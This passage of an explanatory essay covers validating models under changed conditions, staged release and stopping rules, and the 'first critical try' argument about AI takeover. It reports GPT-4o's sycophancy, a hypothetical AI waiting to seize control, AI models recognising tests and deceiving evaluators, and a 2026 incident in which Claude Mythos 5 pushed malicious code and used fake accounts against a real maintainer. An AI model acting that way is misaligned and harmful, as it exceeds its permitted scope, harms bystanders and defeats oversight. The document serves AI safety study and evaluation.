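Holding average coverage too close to its target can also make individual intervals worse. Even perfect 90 percent intervals would miss about 1,000 times in 10,000 predictions, give or take 30 by chance. A method that must always keep the number of misses within a fixed distance of the target will sometimes have to offset past luck by making intervals too wide or too narrow. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that a method can largely avoid this problem if the permitted deviation in the count grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of predictions. Under tighter limits, coverage at individual steps must get worse even when conditions are stable.

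### How a certified model fared when conditions changed

A study from September 2026 measured how well reweighting, new labels and monitoring work when a guarantee's conditions no longer hold. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, examined selective prediction, in which a model answers only when it is confident enough and leaves the other cases to someone else. They used labelled cases to certify that at least 90 percent of the answers given would be right. They then changed the conditions for models that sort users' requests by purpose:

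| Change | Response | Share of answers that were right | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests rise to 30% | None | 75.3% | – |
| Out-of-scope requests rise to 30% | Reweighting, exact weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Out-of-scope requests rise to 30% | Reweighting, estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% of confident right answers become wrong | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
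| 10% of confident right answers become wrong | New labels | – | 0% |

Reweighting corrected for the change in the mix of requests only when the researchers used weights they knew from having created the shift. The models then answered fewer than half of the requests. With estimated weights, the models answered more requests, but their accuracy was below the 90 percent target. Reweighting can't correct for a change in the rule, as when confident right answers become wrong. New labels helped with the smaller change of this kind, but the model then gave only about half as many answers. After the larger change, the researchers couldn't certify any version of the model, so it answered nothing.

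They also tested a monitor that obtained the true answers for 5 percent of requests and checked two signals at 40 points in time. When 2.5 percent of confident right answers became wrong, the monitor detected only 11.3 percent of these shifts within 2,000 "probes". This figure appears to be the share of repeated simulations in which the alarm went off, rather than the share of wrong answers caught.

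The paper doesn't define "probe". If a probe is any request, only about 100 of the 2,000 had labels, and two or three extra errors among 100 are hard to distinguish from chance. If a probe is a labelled request, the 2,000 probes represent 40,000 requests.

The 11.3 percent isn't a general limit on monitoring. The monitor divided its permitted false-alarm rate among its checks, a method that Podkopaev and Ramdas found weaker than a sequential test, and it could also have used more labels. But at 5,000 uses a day, even a shift this small could produce up to 125 extra wrong answers daily while it goes unnoticed.

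### When monitoring can stand in for validation

Monitoring can replace advance validation if failures are visible, detection is faster than the damage, people can reverse the harm, and a fallback exists. A film recommendation model meets all four conditions. Viewers abandon a bad suggestion the same evening, losing an hour at most, and the company can go back to a list of popular titles.

Monitoring is much less suited to a model that approves mortgages. Defaults can take years to appear, and the bank never sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid. It can't easily recover money lent to people who can't repay, and a rejected family may have lost the house to another buyer. Loan officers can take over from the model only if the bank still employs enough of them.

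Meeting some of the conditions may not be enough. Columbia's 16 days in orbit left time to photograph the wing, but a photograph could have saved the crew only if there was also a way to repair the damage or bring them home safely. If the first failure would be a catastrophe, an alarm triggered by failures comes too late.

### Staged release and stopping rules

Releasing a model in stages reduces the damage it can do before outcomes appear. In the earlier example, the company could start with 1 percent of the 5,000 daily uses, which would mean 1,500 uses instead of 150,000 before the first outcome. If all 1,500 turn out well, the 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate below 0.2 percent, which would still allow up to 10 failures a day at full scale. If the company then moved to 10 percent for 30 days, 15,000 good outcomes would lower the bound to 0.02 percent, or one failure a day at full scale.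 Each stage takes 60 days, 30 of use and 30 more for the last outcomes to appear. Staged release works only if the early users resemble the later ones.

A preset stopping rule specifies which result will end the trial and what will replace the model. Without one, people can explain away each bad result, especially under the kind of pressure that led Robert Lund to withdraw his advice against launching Challenger.

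MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, set a safety limit in advance. Earlier studies had tested AI on old mammograms, but no randomised trial had shown how it would affect live screening. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues randomly assigned women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a procedure in which AI scored each mammogram for risk. In the AI group, two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest risk score and one read the rest.

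The most important outcome was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, which would take at least two years to measure. The researchers therefore planned an earlier safety check, based on the number of cancers detected at screening, for when 80,000 women had enrolled. To pass, the AI-supported group needed more than 3 detected cancers per 1,000 women. It had 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the other group, and the trial continued. The final results supported that decision. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, reports 12 percent fewer cancers between screenings in the AI-supported group, although the difference was not statistically significant.

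The safety limit was loose, since AI-supported reading could have found about 40 percent fewer cancers than the usual method and still passed. The check also came late, after nearly 40,000 of the planned 50,000 or so women had already had AI-supported screening, so stopping then would mainly have protected women screened after the trial. The randomly assigned control group was a stronger safeguard, because it showed what the usual method would have found over the same period.

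Releasing a model to a few users first helps only if the developer measures the right thing. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that its tests before release had generally looked good and that the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. Users' approval was a poor test for sycophancy, because a sycophantic model tends to please its users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company could restore an earlier version, but it couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

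## What if the first failure would be too costly to learn from?

Staged release and stopping rules work if people survive the first failures and can correct them. Advanced AI may not meet this condition. Developers observe a system while misbehaviour would do little harm, then rely on it or a stronger successor when misbehaviour could do irreversible harm. In the extreme case, AI could permanently take control from humanity.

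### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out this problem in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" is the period when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "After" is when it could do so if it preferred to. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

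1. At some point, AI systems will have a real option to overpower humanity.
2. From then on, human survival depends on the systems not taking that option.
3. Nobody can safely test whether they will take it, because a genuine test has to include the real option.
4. Developers must therefore rely on tests from Before and a theory of how behaviour carries over to After.
5. If that theory is wrong, nobody gets a second try.

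They compare this to making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town to test whether he would be a safe dictator of the country. The townspeople can still overpower him, so his good conduct shows little about what he would do with an army.

Yudkowsky earlier called this having to succeed on the "first critical try", and wrote that with unlimited retries people would eventually find out which ideas work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that a first critical try isn't always alarming. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water could die if it were poisoned, and couldn't learn from the mistake, but few people worry because poison is so unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers should stop, which also requires showing that failure is reasonably likely. They argue that it is, because nobody understands AI well enough to predict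 how its behaviour will carry over to new conditions.

If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as success would be good, going ahead is worthwhile on average only if the chance of failure is below about 0.1 percent. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 3,000 trials of the real option without a failure, and even one trial would be too dangerous.

In the 2025 essay *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and lists five things that make it harder. Developers may be unable to judge whether complicated behaviour is good. They may recognise bad behaviour but fail to train it away. They can't yet observe some situations, such as a world with much better technology. The system may try to mislead them. They also don't understand how it works inside.

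Carlsmith separates two ways a well-behaved system could turn dangerous. It might have been deceiving its developers all along, or it might have behaved well sincerely until gaining real power changed its behavior. Carlsmith expects deception to be the harder problem, because few sciences have to study something that is trying to mislead the researchers.

### Must there be a sharp step?

People might prevent AI from ever having the option to take over. Carlsmith considers how one system could have that option alone, and how several could take over together, either by coordinating or by each seizing some power at around the same time. Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system. But that defence may depend on other AI systems, which might then be able to take over with the first.

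Even if the option does arise, it could arise gradually, and developers might learn from each step. An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows when this would work. They imagine aliens who will give Earth great wealth if it completes an interstellar delivery at close to the speed of light, and destroy it if it fails. Scientists who knew only Newton's mechanics would have failed despite their excellent record of predictions. Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by less than one part in a billion at 10 km per second, but at half the speed of light, the true momentum is 15 percent higher than the formula gives.

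But at 1 percent of the speed of light the difference is already 0.005 percent, and at 10 percent it is 0.5 percent. If the scientists could send out faster and faster test craft, they would discover the error long before it mattered. They fail in the story because the aliens allow only one delivery.

This works because the error grows smoothly with speed, whereas an AI system's behaviour could change abruptly. Suppose that a system's chance of taking over successfully is 5 percent at its first release and rises by 5 percentage points with each later one. If it tries at the first release, it has a 95 percent chance of failing and giving its developers a warning, but if it waits until success is more likely than not, it will behave perfectly for ten releases and try at the eleventh.

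Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepts that there will be a first critical try, but argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that earlier experiments and failures can teach us something about alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow for experiments Before, but insist that applying the results After depends on an untested theory. They disagree with Christiano mainly about how good that theory can become.

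Carlsmith describes how gradual testing might work. Developers would increase a system's capabilities only while it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly, and only then give it more freedom, so its abilities and opportunities would never change at the same time. They would not need to predict whether today's motives would persist after a leap to vastly superhuman intelligence, because each generation of AI would only have to be safe enough to help make the next one safe.

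This is the strongest reply to the argument, because it replaces one large extrapolation with many smaller ones. But Carlsmith concedes that each step is another try with no room for mistakes. If each of 20 steps independently has a 99 percent chance of going well, the chance that all of them do is 82 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, it is 98 percent.

### Can developers fake the dangerous situation?

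Developers could try to convince a system that it has a dangerous option when it doesn't. Carlsmith writes that this would solve much of the problem if it always worked, but doubts that anyone can count on it. A capable system may see through the deception, and some situations are harder for developers to fake than for the system to check. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people will later have to trust a more capable system than the one that was weak enough to be fooled.

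In every safe test, the dangerous option isn't real. If the system can detect this, the tests and the real situation don't overlap statistically, and more tests of the same kind won't help.

Carlsmith suggests practising on other changes that are safe to study. Suppose an AI system has a button that would give it more computing power, and developers train it not to press the button. They have never tested it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They could leave fans of three other teams out of the training, then check whether the system still avoids pressing the button with them. If it does, the developers would have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans, because football fans are much alike. Carlsmith admits that gaining real power may not resemble any change that developers can rehearse.

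This reasoning also assumes that the system isn't behaving well just because it recognises the test. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a system is safe, a 10 percent chance that it misbehaves whenever it can, and a 10 percent chance that it misbehaves only when nobody is testing it. A system that misbehaves whenever it can would pass the test 5 percent of the time, and the other two kinds would always pass. If the system passes, the assessor's confidence that it is safe should rise from 80 to 88.4 percent. Further passes can never raise it above 88.9 percent, because a safe system and one that recognises every test get the same results.

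### The UK's replay of a real attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had to deal with a related problem in July 2026. It had asked models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, instead attacked a real, unrelated software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people or organisations.

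Here, the model misbehaved in the real world while describing its target as simulated, whereas the usual worry is that a model will recognise a test and behave well. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated why the model did this by replaying the situation offline, using a simulator to supply the outside world's responses.

On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let each model resume the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

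With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. In the main comparison, six of seven models often continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question, because the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

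The replay shows an extrapolation failing under safe conditions. Someone who had judged Mythos 5 by its answers to direct questions would have expected it to stop. The researchers suspect that its training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to questions, but they didn't know enough about that training to check.

### Fewer attacks, more recognition

The researchers then built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to find out how common such attacks are. They counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

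| Developer | Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, while the attack rate rose from one OpenAI model to the next. A low rate doesn't always indicate restraint. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason in its written reasoning was practical obstacles rather than the harm an attack would cause.

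The newer Anthropic models' outputs also mentioned much more often that the model might be in an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as intended. Such mentions appeared in only 2 percent of Mythos 5's runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence whether the newer models behave better or are just better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

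Test recognition could explain most of the improvement in Mythos 5.1's attack rate, but it could explain all of it only if the model recognised almost every test. Suppose that a model never attacks when it recognises a test, and otherwise attacks 60 percent of the time. If it recognises 95 percent of tests, its attack rate is 3 percent. To reach Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3 percent, it would have to recognise 99.5 percent of them. Counting how often a model mentions a test can't show how much recognition explains, because the model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

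A model that thinks its victims are simulated may instead behave worse than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the claim that the results it was receiving were fabricated in 89 percent of runs, so its 32 percent may be too high. Even so, the researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. The July incident supports this advice. So do earlier incidents at Anthropic, in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

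### What a model's internals can show

If testers can't rely on behaviour, they can try to examine how the model reaches its decisions. The easiest evidence to read is its written reasoning. The AISI researchers call this reasoning crucial to their investigation, but only 11 to 57 percent of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

The models' reasoning could also be biased toward one conclusion. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification from the models' answers, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Anthropic found that in one of its own incidents, a monitor would probably not have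 flagged the model's conduct, because the reasoning made it look acceptable.

Researchers can also study the calculations inside the network. Carlsmith expects this to help, especially if AI systems do much of the work, but doubts that it can soon make researchers highly confident that they haven't missed anything important. A superhuman system might use concepts that people can't understand. Yudkowsky and Soares object that researchers can apply what they learn from one mind to a more capable successor only by relying on an untested theory of how minds change.

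In the spring-and-damper example, physics gave a reason to expect the damping to vary less with a heavier weight. Developers would need a similar reason to expect that whatever restrains a model now will be at least as strong when it has real power, and nobody has one. The mechanisms that researchers have found inside language models sometimes fail to explain how a model does the same task when it is worded differently, which is a far smaller change than gaining real power.

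Clear signs of deception inside a model would be enough to stop a release, but a method that finds none may have missed them. Carlsmith also warns against training a model until a detector stops finding deception, because this may teach the model to hide deception. Using the detector only to check the finished model is less likely to have that effect.

### How engineers manage without a full trial

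Engineers sometimes succeed on the first critical try, and Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing. By July 1969, earlier missions had already tested much of what the landing required. Unmanned craft had landed on the Moon and shown that its surface would bear their weight. Apollo 10 had flown the lander to within about 15 km of the surface and back. For most of Apollo 11's descent, the crew could still have abandoned the landing and returned to orbit.

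Engineers test a Mars lander's parachute in a wind tunnel and its engines on a stand, then use physics to predict how the parts will work together. They can't rehearse the whole landing on Earth, where gravity is stronger and the air is far thicker. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers with "robust tools, strong predictive theories" can sometimes succeed on the first try, but say that AI clearly lacks these.

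Even good theory doesn't prevent every mistake. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program produced thruster data in imperial units and another read the data as metric. NASA could avoid the mistake on later probes, but people might not get that chance after losing control of AI.

AI developers can test the components around a model, such as the barriers between a test and the internet. AISI has strengthened its own barriers since July, on the principle that they must prevent harm even if a model tries to cause it. But developers can't test a model's parts separately and then use a trusted theory to combine the results into a prediction of how the whole model will behave.

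A safety margin allows for errors in an estimate. If engineers expect a cable to carry 10 tonnes and build it to hold 15, the cable survives even if the true load is 50 percent higher than they expected. To choose the margin, they need to measure load and strength on the same scale and have some idea of how wrong the estimate could be.

Developers can get a similar safety margin for a model's abilities by testing it under more favourable conditions than it will have in use. If it still can't do something dangerous, there is some room for error. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests of this kind, with internet access and some safety filters switched off. Such permissive conditions carry a risk, since in the July incident they also allowed the model to reach real people. The margin shrinks as models improve, and it is hard to say how much is left because METR has had difficulty measuring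 the newest systems.

Nobody has a comparable scale for a model's willingness to do harm. UK AISI says that finding out what a model will do is a much harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do. Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, which puts its attack rate in such exercises below about 1 percent if the runs were independent. That result doesn't show how much more temptation the model could resist.

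If engineers can't establish a margin, they can decide not to proceed. This requires a limit set in advance, a way to measure whether a system has reached it, and someone with the authority to stop the work. AI developers can delay their own systems, but a delay protects people only if rival developers also wait. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, therefore calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that developers would agree on these limits and have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each one.

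This would put the idea of small steps into practice, but it is only a proposal so far, and it needs a good measure of step size. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki has suggested perplexity. But OpenAI's perplexity figures have recently diverged from broader measures of capability, so a small change in perplexity could mean a large change in what a system can do.

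A limit also has to hold under commercial pressure, which Robert Lund's 53 °F limit for Challenger did not. An AI company that reached an agreed limit would have to hold back a product its customers and investors were waiting for, probably without proof that the product was dangerous.
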